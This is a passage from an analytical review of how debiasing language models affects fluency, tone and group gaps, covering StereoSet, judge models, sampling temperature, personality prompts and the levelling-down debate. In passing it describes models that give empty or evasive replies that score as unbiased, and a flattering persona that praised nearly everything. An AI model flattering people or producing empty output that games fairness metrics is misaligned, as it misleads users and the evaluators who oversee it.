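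Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments, one for each combination of model, method and target (gender, profession, race or religion), and tested every debiased model on all four categories. ICAT improved significantly in the targeted category in 20.6 percent of cases and got significantly worse in the other categories in 31.5 percent. Averaged over methods and targets, the LMS fell in seven of the ten models, generally by more in the smaller ones. The instruction-tuned Qwen model became both less coherent and more stereotyped.

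Telling the model in the prompt to avoid stereotypes lowered the stereotype score in the targeted category in only 45 percent of runs, no better than chance. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5 percent, but the researchers trained it on StereoSet examples, so some of its success may come from training on examples similar to those in the test.

The methods may have damaged the models' command of language less than the paper suggests. Methods that targeted profession lowered the ICAT for profession by 3.2 points on average, which Chand and colleagues attribute to harm to core linguistic abilities. But ICAT also falls when the stereotype score moves away from 50, and three of the four methods failed to lower that score in more than half of their runs, so some of the drop could be due to unsuccessful debiasing.

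The scale also has a problem at the low end. The paper gives a guessing model an LMS of 50, but its formula gives 67, because the unrelated sentence ranks first only a third of the time. (Guessing gives 50 if each meaningful sentence is compared with the unrelated one separately.) A guessing model would therefore have an ICAT of 67, higher than that of the coherent but biased model in the example above.

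Critics have also found spelling and grammar errors in StereoSet's items, and some "stereotypes" that don't reflect a harmful belief. Its religion category has only 78 items in this test, so a single changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. Debiasing aimed at other categories had both its best and its worst side effects on religion, and Chand and colleagues suggest the small sample as one possible reason. The most serious limitation for the question of emotional range is that the model only ranks sentences and doesn't write any, so it could rank them all sensibly and still write flat text.

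### Language models as judges

Sivakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the replies of debiased models from 1 to 5 for fluency and coherence. They tried several debiasing prompts and rated the replies from the most effective ones. One of these, a causality-based prompt, first has the model reason with neutral placeholders and then asks again with the original words. The others simply assert the opposite of a stereotype, for example that all (or most) flutists are men and all (or most) drummers are women. The bias and accuracy figures here are for Llama 3 8B, and the quality scores are presumably for the same model:

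| Prompt | Bias | Accuracy | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 94.9% | 4.74 |
| Causality-based | 5.7 | 90.3% | 4.60 |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 9.3 | 96.0% | 4.53 |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 18.1 | 87.9% | 4.31 |

Sivakumar and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that debiasing doesn't significantly affect fluency or coherence because all the quality scores are within half a point of the baseline. With more than 3,100 sentences and five runs, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.02, so even the smallest drop is real. The largest drop, 0.43 points, is equivalent to about one reply in nine falling from a perfect 5 to a 1. Half a point is a large drop when the undebiased model scores only a quarter of a point below the maximum.

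The replies are also answers to multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about fluency and even less about emotional range. Accuracy is more informative, and it sometimes fell sharply. The causality-based prompt lowered Falcon 40B's accuracy from 92.8 to 77.1 percent. On another set of questions, about physical appearance, it lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 76.5 to 59.4 percent.

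Reversing the stereotype can also overshoot. Llama 3 70B had a bias of only 9.9 before debiasing and 29.0, mostly in the opposite direction, after the "all" prompt. The same prompt reduced bias in the smaller Llama, so a developer who tested it only there would have missed the increase in the larger model.

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) gives a judge a much larger role. In the most successful version, a model proposes a word to fill a gap in a sentence, and GPT-4o-mini rates the word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. If the fairness rating is below 0.8, the judge writes a criticism and the model tries again, up to five times. The program keeps the word with the best combined rating. On 100 English sentences, this raised average fairness by 0.34 to 0.39 in four instruction-following models, from a little over 0.5 to around 0.9. Fluency also rose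 slightly.

The method itself partly accounts for this gain, because the program replaces a word only if the new one has a better combined rating, and the final evaluation uses the same judge and the same two ratings. The results show that the models can find words that GPT-4o-mini rates better. No people rated the sentences, so it is unknown whether readers would agree.

The gains were smaller when the models wrote freely. Raheem had them continue ten prompts for 20 words each, with the judge checking every word. For GPT-4o-mini, which was both writer and judge, fairness rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 and fluency stayed above 0.78. The three smaller models became much less fluent, with scores as low as 0.14 for one method. Checking one word at a time probably makes it hard for a small model to plan a sentence.

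In one of the ten prompts, all the nurses immediately look to a new lead surgeon. GPT-4o-mini originally continued the prompt with "him" and received a fairness rating of 0.30, while the debiased version wrote "her" and received 1.00. Three of the ten prompts concern gender, and the same improvement on all three would account for the entire average gain.

The surgeon example also shows why a fairness rating for a single text can't replace a measure of the gap between groups. A model that calls every surgeon "her" is as lopsided as one that calls every surgeon "him", but it would get a perfect rating on this prompt. Another prompt shows how debiasing could narrow emotional range. In it, airline passengers notice a bearded man reading Arabic script, and "several of them began to". A realistic story might have them stare or complain, which would describe prejudice without endorsing it. If the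 judge marks that down as biased, the method will favor a more pleasant story about a different event, in which the passengers behave well.

Scores from judge models can also rise when debiasing has obviously damaged the text. In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) applied SentenceDebias to GPT-2, and 94.9 percent of the resulting continuations repeated themselves. On questions about common misconceptions, the overlap between the debiased model's answers and human-written ones fell from 0.42 to 0.04, yet the score from a judge model rose from 35 to 57.

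### Quality by fixed rules

A program can also score quality by rules, which is cheap and gives the same result every time. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, did this in a study of political bias. They found a direction in the models' activations that separates left-leaning from right-leaning statements, or libertarian from authoritarian ones, and added it to the activations while the model wrote. Their quality score starts at 1 and subtracts up to three penalties:

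$$Q = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ 1 - P_{\text{length}} - P_{\text{diversity}} - P_{\text{coherence}})\big)$$

| Penalty | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Fewer than 10 words | 0.3 |
| Length | More than 200 words | 0.2 |
| Diversity | Fewer than 60% of the words are different | 0.3 |
| Coherence | The program finds no grammatical sentence | 0.4 |

Suppose a model responds to every political statement with "This is a question on which people hold different views, and each side has its reasons." The sentence is grammatical and its 16 words are all different, so no penalty applies and it scores 1.0. A passionate, well-argued reply can't score higher. A sentence of similar length about the weather would also score 1.0, because the formula doesn't take the prompt into account.

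The study's main bias score rewards the same evasive sentence. It counts keywords from two opposing lists, for example "equality" and "justice" against "traditional" and "heritage", and computes

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{n_{\text{positive}} - n_{\text{negative}}}{n_{\text{positive}} + n_{\text{negative}} + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The evasive sentence contains no keywords, so its bias is 0, which is perfect. A reply with a single keyword gets the worst possible score of 1 or −1, even if the word is "growth" in a balanced sentence about the economy. A long reply with five keywords from one side and four from the other has a bias of only 0.11. The easiest way to do well on both measures is to avoid political vocabulary altogether.

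Nadeem and colleagues report that their method removed up to half of the social bias in English, and that quality stayed around 0.85 to 0.9 in Urdu and Punjabi. Replies were limited to 100 tokens and so would rarely if ever reach 200 words, which means each penalty here lowers the score by at least 0.3. If no reply had more than one penalty, an average of 0.85 to 0.9 means that between a quarter and a half of the replies were penalized. The average doesn't show whether those replies were very short, repetitive or ungrammatical. The results are compatible with both balanced political writing and text that avoids taking any position. Nadeem and colleagues warn that steering may suppress legitimate views or make different ones more alike.

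### Retraining and altered data

Swapping gendered words in the training text is one of the oldest debiasing methods, but it can produce odd sentences. To fix this, Parihar and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model, rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30 percent of rewrites for which the model to be debiased showed the most uncertainty about meaning. Compared with plain swapping, this raised GPT-2's LMS from 69.6 to 75.3, close to the original 77.5, and lowered its stereotype score slightly further, from 57.3 to 56.1. Most of the loss in LMS from plain swapping therefore seems to come from poor training sentences rather than from the debiasing itself. However, they debiased only small base models, the largest a Llama with a billion parameters.

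Changing the data can have side effects on groups that the change wasn't about. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, edited Wikipedia by removing stereotyped sentences about a group, removing all sentences that mention it, or swapping references to groups. They then trained models on the result, mostly TinyBERT and GPT-2. They also gave Llama-2-7B additional training on a version without sentences that mention women. Its stereotype scores for each group, where 50 is ideal, changed as follows:

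| Llama-2-7B | Women | Men | Black people | White people | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.7 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 59.5 |
| After | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 55.5 |

The model became less stereotyped about four groups and more so about Black people and Christians. Its LMS fell by a point, but its combined score, ICAT, rose from 64.2 to 66.4, which on its own would show only an improvement. The increases in stereotyping about Black people and Christians are only 1.3 points each and come from a single training run, so they may be noise. The experiments with the smaller models are better evidence for side effects because they cover many combinations of data and training, although each combination also used only one random seed.

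Some methods make a model's predictions the same for every group, an approach that Huang and colleagues' experiment showed can cost relevance. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, do this with a method called HEIMAT. It builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, for example a young woman or another kind of person who often appears in a hospital, and asks the model to predict the person's job. It then trains the model to reduce

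$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's distribution over next words for prompt $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average distribution. The loss is zero when all the distributions are identical, even if the model predicts the same useless word for every prompt. Huang and colleagues' training includes an ordinary prediction loss that penalizes this, but HEIMAT does not.

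HEIMAT lowered Llama-2's StereoSet score for gender from 70.6 to 55.5 and for race from 63.0 to 53.2. Lan and colleagues also checked whether debiasing harmed language understanding, and they report that performance held up. Their tests don't measure the tone of what the model writes.

Debiasing may also reduce a model's knowledge. Korkmaz and colleagues tested debiased versions of GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, showed the clearest loss. After training on gender-swapped text, its psychology score fell from 44.0 to 38.9 percent and its overall score fell from 24.6 to 22.8 percent. Llama-2-7B's overall score changed by less than one point under every debiasing method.

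Korkmaz and colleagues also find that debiasing lowered scores in the humanities, social sciences and professional subjects in 76 percent of cases for GPT-2, 67 percent for Phi-2 and 57 percent for Llama-2-7B. They take this as evidence that debiasing damages larger models less. That may be true, but random changes alone would lower about half the scores. GPT-2 also had little knowledge to lose, since its overall score of 10.5 percent is about what guessing gives on questions with ten options.

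The paper proposes training a model on good and bad examples side by side, so that it learns to avoid both toxic text and made-up facts. When Llama-2-7B summarised Reddit posts, this lowered the toxicity of its summaries from 0.083 to 0.068 and raised a score for faithfulness to the post from 0.040 to 0.325. Training on gender-swapped text lowered toxicity much further, to 0.021, but slightly reduced faithfulness. The new method used Reddit posts and their summaries as training data, so much of its gain in faithfulness could come from practice at the task. Toxicity is also measured across all the text, so it doesn't show whether the model treats groups alike.

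### Refusals and empty replies

A model's measured bias can fall because its replies are empty. The most extreme case in Korkmaz and colleagues' study is Phi-2 with an added instruction to avoid bias, which gave only empty replies when it had to continue web text that might lead to toxic language. Its toxicity was 0.000, the best result in the study, although the original model's was only 0.002. An empty-reply rate of exactly 100 percent looks more like a technical fault, perhaps in the format of the prompt, than like caution.

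The problem did not show up in the knowledge tests. Phi-2 answered 24.7 percent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with the same debiasing method and 24.6 percent without it. Researchers who measured only toxicity and knowledge would have concluded that the method was completely successful.

Open refusals, with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am not sure", were rare. They rose from 1.3 percent of Llama-2-7B's replies to 2.0 percent with Self-Debias and 1.8 percent with an added instruction. But these are base models, which have had little training in refusing. The rates could be much higher in chat models, which developers often train to decline sensitive requests.

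Refusals can distort a group gap in either direction. In the earlier example, texts about group A have a mean sentiment of 0.70 and texts about group B have a mean of 0.60. If the model refuses 80 percent of prompts about each group, and the scorer gives every refusal a neutral 0.5, the means become 0.54 and 0.52. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, even though the other replies still differ by 0.10. If the model instead refuses half of the prompts about B and none about A, B's mean falls to 0.55 and the gap grows to 0.15.

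Leaving refusals out of the calculation doesn't fully solve this. A model might refuse the prompts that would have led to negative text about B, and the remaining texts would look more positive without any change in how the model writes. A study would need to report the refusal rate for each group next to the scores, and ideally compare groups only on prompts the model answered for both.

In half of the WinoBias sentences, the pronoun could refer to either occupation. The model can answer "Unknown", which is correct for these ambiguous sentences and wrong for the rest. For Llama 3 8B, the causality-based prompt reduced bias on the ambiguous sentences from 48.7 to 8.5 points, while accuracy on the clear ones fell by less than five points. A model that always answered "Unknown" would show no bias, but its accuracy on the clear sentences would be zero. The figures therefore suggest that the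 prompt mostly stopped the model from guessing when the sentence was ambiguous.

When Sivakumar and colleagues told Llama 3 70B to avoid bias and then to reflect on its own reply, it rewrote every sentence instead of answering the question. They gave it no scores for that method, which is better than counting the replies as unbiased.

### How favorably the text describes people

None of the measures so far shows whether debiasing makes text kinder. *BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it reports regard before and after debiasing. Instruction-tuned models continued texts and held conversations about people of different ages, genders, races and religions. GPT-4 scored each result for stereotypes, and a classifier from Sheng and colleagues' project scored it for regard. The table averages the continuation results over the four categories. Lower bias and higher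 regard are better.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: bias | Llama 3 8B: regard | Mistral 7B: bias | Mistral 7B: regard | Qwen 2.5 14B: bias | Qwen 2.5 14B: regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 0.42 | 22.3 | 0.48 | 20.0 | 0.38 |
| Self-debiasing by explanation | 14.9 | 0.24 | 20.8 | 0.36 | 20.4 | 0.35 |
| Self-debiasing by reprompting | 16.0 | 0.29 | 22.1 | 0.38 | 19.7 | 0.39 |
| DExperts | 17.6 | 0.32 | 20.8 | 0.41 | 18.6 | 0.41 |
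| BiasDPO | 17.9 | 0.35 | 21.1 | 0.49 | 16.5 | 0.48 |
| BiasFilter | 10.5 | 0.45 | 16.8 | 0.56 | 15.9 | 0.48 |

In self-debiasing by explanation, the model points out possible stereotypes before it answers. In self-debiasing by reprompting, it answers and then revises the answer to remove bias. BiasDPO trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is more biased than the other.

Self-debiasing by explanation gives the clearest sign of a hidden tradeoff in these studies. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the bias score by a tenth and regard by more than two fifths. The model used fewer stereotypes, but it also described people less favorably. It may have written more negative text or replaced warm descriptions with neutral ones, and average regard doesn't show which. The same method lowered regard by a quarter on Mistral 7B but had little effect on Qwen.

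BiasFilter lowered bias and raised regard on all three models. It has the model write several alternatives for each stretch of 128 tokens, scores them with a second model trained to recognise fairer text, and continues only from the best ones. The original model could have written every passage, so fluency should be preserved, and Cheng and colleagues report that fluency and diversity were maintained or improved. GPT-4 provided both the ratings used to train the filter and the final bias scores, so the lower scores are partly circular evidence. The rise in regard is stronger evidence because a separate classifier measured it.

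Even these figures don't show that debiasing helped the groups that needed it. Cheng and colleagues average regard over everyone in a category, so their results for gender don't give separate values for men and women. The averages also don't show how much regard varied from text to text. The filter might have made the models less likely to describe a person behaving badly, even when the story required it.

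## Experiments that shift the tone for every group

Some experiments change the tone of everything a model writes without trying to correct its treatment of any group. Their results show how far the gap between groups can change independently of how well the model treats each group. In one experiment, changing how GPT-2 and GPT-Neo choose words shrank the gap but made text about both groups worse. In another, giving newer chat models a personality changed their tone considerably but rarely changed the gap by a measurable amount.

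### Sampling settings in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

In their 2022 study, Dhamala and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 model and GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model modeled on GPT-3. They varied only the sampling settings, trying nine values of p in top-p sampling (0.1 to 0.9), ten values of k in top-k sampling (10 to 2,000) and six temperatures (0.4 to 0.9). At each setting, the models wrote 100 one-sentence continuations of every prompt. Some prompts were simple openings such as "The man worked as", covering eleven groups defined by sex, race, religion or sexual orientation. The rest were BOLD's prompts about men and women.

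The link between varied wording and negative text also held for the BOLD prompts, with correlations above 0.90. When p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of negative words in GPT-Neo's sentences about Christians rose from 0.34 to 1.67 percent, while for atheists it rose only from 2.26 to 2.63 percent. The link probably arises because a low p limits a model to its few most likely phrases, which were rarely negative for Christians. A higher p lets in less likely words, which are more often negative.

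Human raters also scored 150 texts from each setting for quality, from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent). The temperatures that gave more negative text mostly gave worse text too. Three of the four correlations between quality and negativity for temperature lie between −0.84 and −0.88, and with six temperatures, anything beyond about −0.81 is significant at the 5 percent level. For top-p and top-k, the correlations range from −0.73 to 0.27. Dhamala and colleagues conclude that quality and negativity are not correlated, because the correlations varied and several were not significant. That is reasonable for top-p and top-k but harder to accept for temperature.

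### A gap that closes while both groups lose

The effect of temperature on GPT-2's texts about men and women, mentioned earlier, is the clearest case of levelling down in this literature. The table shows both this and a second case from the same study, the effect of increasing p on GPT-Neo's texts about Christians and atheists. The figures are percentages of texts with negative regard.

| Setting | Better-treated group | Worse-treated group | Difference | Ratio |
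|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, lower temperature | 15.6 (women) | 26.6 (men) | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2, higher temperature | 28.1 (women) | 32.9 (men) | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-Neo, lower p | 14.2 (Christians) | 37.6 (atheists) | 23.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-Neo, higher p | 34.9 (Christians) | 45.5 (atheists) | 10.6 | 1.3 |

More than half of each gap disappears, but the model treats both groups worse. Women lose 12.5 points and men lose 6.3, which is harsher than levelling down as defined earlier, where the worse-treated group stays where it was. This isn't flattening either, because the ratio falls along with the difference, so the model does treat the two groups more alike.

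A simplified model of temperature explains most of this. Suppose a text's regard depends on a single choice between a negative word and some other word, to which the network gives scores $u_{\text{neg}}$ and $u_{\text{other}}$. At temperature $T$, the odds of the negative word are

$$\frac{P(\text{neg})}{P(\text{other})} = e^{(u_{\text{neg}} - u_{\text{other}})/T}$$

The logarithm of the odds is inversely proportional to the temperature, so going from 0.4 to 0.9, presumably the two temperatures behind the GPT-2 figures, multiplies it by 0.44. That would raise women's 15.6 percent to 32 percent and men's 26.6 percent to 39 percent, narrowing the gap to about 7 points. The actual figures are 28.1 percent, 32.9 percent and 4.8 points. The agreement is only rough because a sentence involves many choices, but the calculation gets the direction and approximate size of the changes right.

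Raising the temperature moves every group's share of negative texts towards 50 percent, and the group furthest from 50 percent has the furthest to move. That group was women, because negative texts about them were rarer. If most texts had been negative to begin with, the same change would have helped both groups. Negative shares of 70 and 80 percent would have fallen to about 59 and 65 percent, and the gap would again have shrunk by almost half. A gap that narrows under added randomness therefore doesn't show whether the texts about either group became less negative.

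Text generated at high temperature may be clumsy, and the regard classifier may misread it. Dhamala and colleagues tested this by swapping words at random in 1,489 well-written sentences. With the heaviest scrambling, the share classified as negative fell from 23.9 to 21.7 percent, so garbled wording can't explain the rise. Chance is a bigger concern for any single gap. If each group had ten simple prompts, and so 1,000 texts per setting, the 6.2-point fall in the gap between men and women would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. But average gaps also fell with higher p and k, which makes a fluke unlikely.

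The study also found that the value of p can affect which group the text favors. GPT-2's text was more favorable to Christians below a p of about 0.65 and to Muslims above it.

### Sampling in newer models

Sampling still affects measured bias in newer models, but the direction varies. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered a bias score for model-written code from 0.51 to 0.43 and code quality from 0.71 to 0.65. Models with built-in reasoning barely changed. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns Nepali culture, the same increase raised models' agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating fairness in generative models, counted stereotyped keywords in texts about Christian and Muslim men and women. Looser sampling changed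 the rate by between −0.2 and +2.3 percentage points, a much smaller effect than in GPT-2.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) had models make judicial decisions and found that higher temperatures produced fewer statistically significant biases but less consistent decisions. The inconsistency could explain the drop, because random variation makes a bias of the same size harder to detect.

*Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many words at a time over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Across 24 combinations of settings, each model's bias score varied by more than 40 percent. Debiasing lowered the scores on average but left much of this variation. After one kind of additional training, LLaDA ranked anywhere from first to third among three debiased models, depending on the settings. A developer who debiases a model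 and then speeds up its sampling would need to measure the bias again.

### Personality prompts

Feng and colleagues shifted the tone with a short instruction to act as someone with a certain personality. They took the descriptions from HEXACO, a psychological model with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each trait had a high and a low version, making twelve personalities. A highly agreeable person, for example, forgives wrongs, judges others leniently and stays calm. GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2 continued BOLD prompts under each personality and also without any personality instruction. VADER then scored the sentiment of the texts from −1 to +1.

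The between-group sentiment gap is the average difference in mean sentiment over all pairs of groups. The amplification gap is how much adding a personality to a model changes that gap. If a personality shifts sentiment equally for every group, the amplification gap is zero. Twelve personalities, three models and four categories (gender, race, religion and political ideology) give 144 amplification gaps, which the paper calls cells.

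Tone changed widely, and the groups in a category tended to move together. For many traits, both the high and the low version made text more positive than the default. Agreeableness behaved more as expected, with text usually becoming more positive from low to high. But only a small minority of the 144 cells had a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero. The published gaps also show no general drift, as 79 are smaller than the default, 64 are larger and one is the same.

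Among the exceptions, high agreeableness reduced GPT-4o-mini's racial gap by 0.11, while high emotionality increased its religious gap by 0.10. Low agreeableness increased LLaMA's gender gap by 0.28 (the paper's table of gaps implies 0.30). Only one of DeepSeek's 48 cells changed reliably.

### How strong the null result is

The experiment is good evidence that a large change in tone doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. It is much weaker evidence that the gaps stayed the same, because most group means are based on about 50 texts. GPT-4o-mini's default gender gap was 0.17, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.30. Judging by that interval's width, a change would have to reach about 0.18 to be distinguishable from noise. Even a personality that removed the gender gap completely might therefore not have produced a detectable change. Under high openness, the measured gap did fall to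 0.009, which is almost zero.

The exceptions are also uncertain, because all twelve personalities are compared with the same default measurement, and an error in it distorts every comparison. GPT-4o-mini's default racial gap, 0.15, was larger than the gap under eleven of the twelve personalities, and its default religious gap, 0.08, was smaller than under all twelve. The personalities could have narrowed one gap and widened the other, but the same pattern would appear if they had no effect and the default sample happened to overstate the racial gap and understate the religious one. The paper's intervals allow for error in the default, but significant results that share a default don't independently confirm each other.

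Fifty texts per group are too few to confirm or refute Feng and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o-mini's racial gap narrowed without closing. With samples of that size, two groups that the model treats identically would still differ by about 0.05 on average, and the gap under high agreeableness was 0.04.

The paper reports several of these problems. Its intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons, and about seven of 144 would exclude zero by chance alone. The choice of scorer also affects the direction of the change in the gap much more than the direction of the change in tone. When another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rescored a subset of the texts, it agreed with VADER on the direction for tone in 75.7 percent of cells, but on the direction for the gap in only 54.2 percent, little better than chance.

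Feng and colleagues also limit their conclusion to light interventions. Longer descriptions, worked examples or further training might change bias where a short description didn't. The researchers used only the extremes of each trait, and they didn't test characters with a name, a sex and a social background, which many commercial chatbots have.

### Agreeable and flattering personalities

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier experiment, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*. They used the same six traits with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and they recommend high agreeableness and high honesty-humility as easy ways to reduce bias. Their evidence comes from the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different groups. The ambiguous questions don't give enough information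 for an answer, so the right response is "unknown". A score of 100 means every answer follows the stereotype, and −100 means every answer goes against it.

High agreeableness lowered GPT-4o-mini's average score from 1.55 to 0.54, but left Llama's almost unchanged (1.50 and 1.54) and moved Qwen's slightly further from zero (−0.07 to −0.36). GPT-4o-mini's average overstates the improvement because positive and negative scores, such as its default 8.3 for religion and −6.6 for socioeconomic status, cancel out. With signs ignored, its average over the eleven categories fell by a quarter, from 2.9 to 2.2, instead of by two thirds. Low agreeableness had a clearer effect and raised Llama's average to 6.4. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a hostile personality increases bias than that a kind one reduces it.

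Feng and colleagues found that personalities either increased BBQ bias or left it unchanged, but the two studies are hard to compare. Both used the same formula to score GPT-4o-mini, yet its default score for physical appearance was 0.8 in one and 70 in the other. Feng and colleagues' scores are all multiples of about 3.3, which suggests only thirty questions per category, but a small sample can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The wording of the instructions or the choice of questions must matter a great deal.

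The results for free text are more useful here, because Wang and colleagues report the share of positive texts for each group. These are the percentages for BOLD prompts about American actors and actresses, averaged over the three models:

| Personality | Actors | Actresses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 34.1 | 8.0 |
| Low agreeableness | 23.3 | 34.2 | 10.9 |
| High agreeableness | 49.3 | 59.9 | 10.6 |
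| Low honesty-humility | 95.1 | 95.7 | 0.6 |

High agreeableness made positive texts much more common for both sexes. The gap widened by 2.6 points, which is within the sampling error for 900 texts per sex. A study would have found a large improvement if it reported only the texts about men, but none if it reported only the gap.

Low honesty-humility nearly eliminated the gap, but it did so by making the models praise almost everything. The prompt describes a person who "flatters others to get what you want". The share of positive texts over all BOLD prompts rose from 34.5 to 92.0 percent in GPT-4o-mini and from 21.8 to 85.8 percent in Qwen, which leaves little room for a difference between groups. In one example, the prompt had someone threatening to call his critics something rude, and GPT-4o-mini had him call them an "absolute genius". Wang and colleagues advise against using this personality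 because insincere praise could erode trust and lead people to bad decisions.

### Whether levelling down is worth having

The GPT-2 result raises a moral question that philosophers have debated for decades. If equality is good in itself, then making everyone equally badly off is an improvement in at least one respect, even if it benefits nobody. Critics who reject the premise for this reason are making the levelling-down objection. In one version, a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better to let all three drown. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by also valuing other things, such as people's welfare.

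Mittelstadt and colleagues apply the debate to machine learning with the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white ones. The hospital can first lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap remains. The hospital could close it by flagging fewer white patients, but that would miss cancers the system used to catch without helping any Black patients.

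They object to that second step for four reasons. It harms the better-treated group for no purpose when performance is valuable in itself. It shows a lack of equal concern for people, and can stigmatise them and weaken solidarity between groups. Their example is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them. It wastes a chance to improve things for the people fairness research is meant to help. It conflicts with most theories of justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that hold that everyone should have enough.

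They also consider what could justify levelling down. A strict egalitarian needs no further reason, and some laws require equal treatment however one achieves it. Otherwise, levelling down has to lead to a later benefit. It can remove an entrenched advantage that is too expensive to extend to everyone, such as the funding of men's college sports. It can also be a protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could make a system worse for its main customers to stop its release until it worked for others.

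Mittelstadt and colleagues think such reasons rarely apply in machine learning, because levelling down usually happens by accident when developers optimise a measure of equality. GPT-2's temperature fits that description, since nobody wanted worse text about women as a means to some other goal.

The problem also occurs outside research. After a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities to make their audience less skewed. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system did better on the settlement's measure but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) shows that a model can score as less fair than another on a common measure of fairness between groups even when it performs better for every group.

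### Minimum rates

As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates. Instead of requiring equal performance $M$ for every group $a$, a developer sets a level $m$ that every group must reach:

$$M_a \ge m \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Making one group worse off, or "levelling down", never helps to meet a minimum rate set for every group. In tests on census data, where a classifier approved men more often than women, setting a minimum approval rate made the two rates equal by raising only the rate for women. This reduced overall accuracy more than the ordinary methods did, which also lower the rate for men. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) can enforce such minimums, for instance by requiring a medical classifier to find at least 70 percent of true cases in each group.

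For generated text, the equivalent is a cap on the share of texts with negative regard. Applied to GPT-2's figures for women and men, it gives these results:

| Requirement | Lower temperature (15.6% and 26.6%) | Higher temperature (28.1% and 32.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of at most 5 points | Fails | Passes |
| At most 25% negative per group | Fails for men | Fails for both |
| At most 27% negative per group | Passes | Fails for both |
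| At most 30% negative per group | Passes | Fails for men |
| At most 35% negative per group | Passes | Passes |

The higher temperature does better on the gap requirement. But both groups have fewer negative texts at the lower temperature, so the lower temperature meets any cap on negative texts that the higher one meets.

The last row shows the main weakness of a cap, since a model passes a generous one despite writing negatively about men 11 points more often than about women. A sensible test would use the cap to rule out bad settings and the gap to compare the ones that remain. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard equality measures as useful warnings, and object mainly to using them to choose a model. Setting the cap is also a moral decision that cannot be derived from a formula. With 1,000 texts per group, the standard error of the men's share would be about 1.4 points, so 26.6 percent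 would not be a convincing pass under a cap of 27.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns about some similar-sounding fairness criteria, which require the same share of each group to be above a threshold. A developer can meet them by lowering the share in every group, so they also permit levelling down. A minimum rate has to apply to each group separately, without requiring equal rates across groups.

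### Tone is not like a diagnosis

The argument against levelling down does not fully apply to tone. Its first objection depends on performance being valuable in itself, as it is when a system detects cancer, but a more positive text is not always a better one. Wang and colleagues' flattering personality would meet almost any minimum rate for tone, yet for BOLD's prompts about fascism it raised the share of positive texts from 23 to 75 percent and lowered the share of negative ones from 17 to 4 percent.

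Screening has a similar loophole, since a hospital worried about missed cancers could send everyone for follow-up tests. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that it shouldn't because tests are scarce and false alarms reduce accuracy. Nothing comparable stops a model from using cheerful words everywhere. A minimum rate for tone therefore needs a second requirement in place of accuracy, such as a minimum difference in tone between texts about happy and sad events. Without one, the minimum rate would also favor the strictest sampling, since GPT-2's least varied text was its least negative.

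The objections apply much better to regard. In one of the 2022 study's examples, GPT-2 made the woman in a prompt a prostitute who was later arrested, while at the same setting it made the man a mechanic. Fewer gratuitous sentences like that about women would be an improvement whatever the mood of the text, and more of them about men would not make up for the ones about women. A model can also write respectfully about men without writing less respectfully about women, so the argument for levelling down when sports budgets are limited doesn't apply here.

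The objection about equal concern is weaker, because raising the sampling temperature doesn't express contempt for anyone, whereas closing the swimming pools expressed contempt for Black residents. But a disparaging sentence can stigmatise people even if nobody intended it, since readers see the text and not the setting that produced it.
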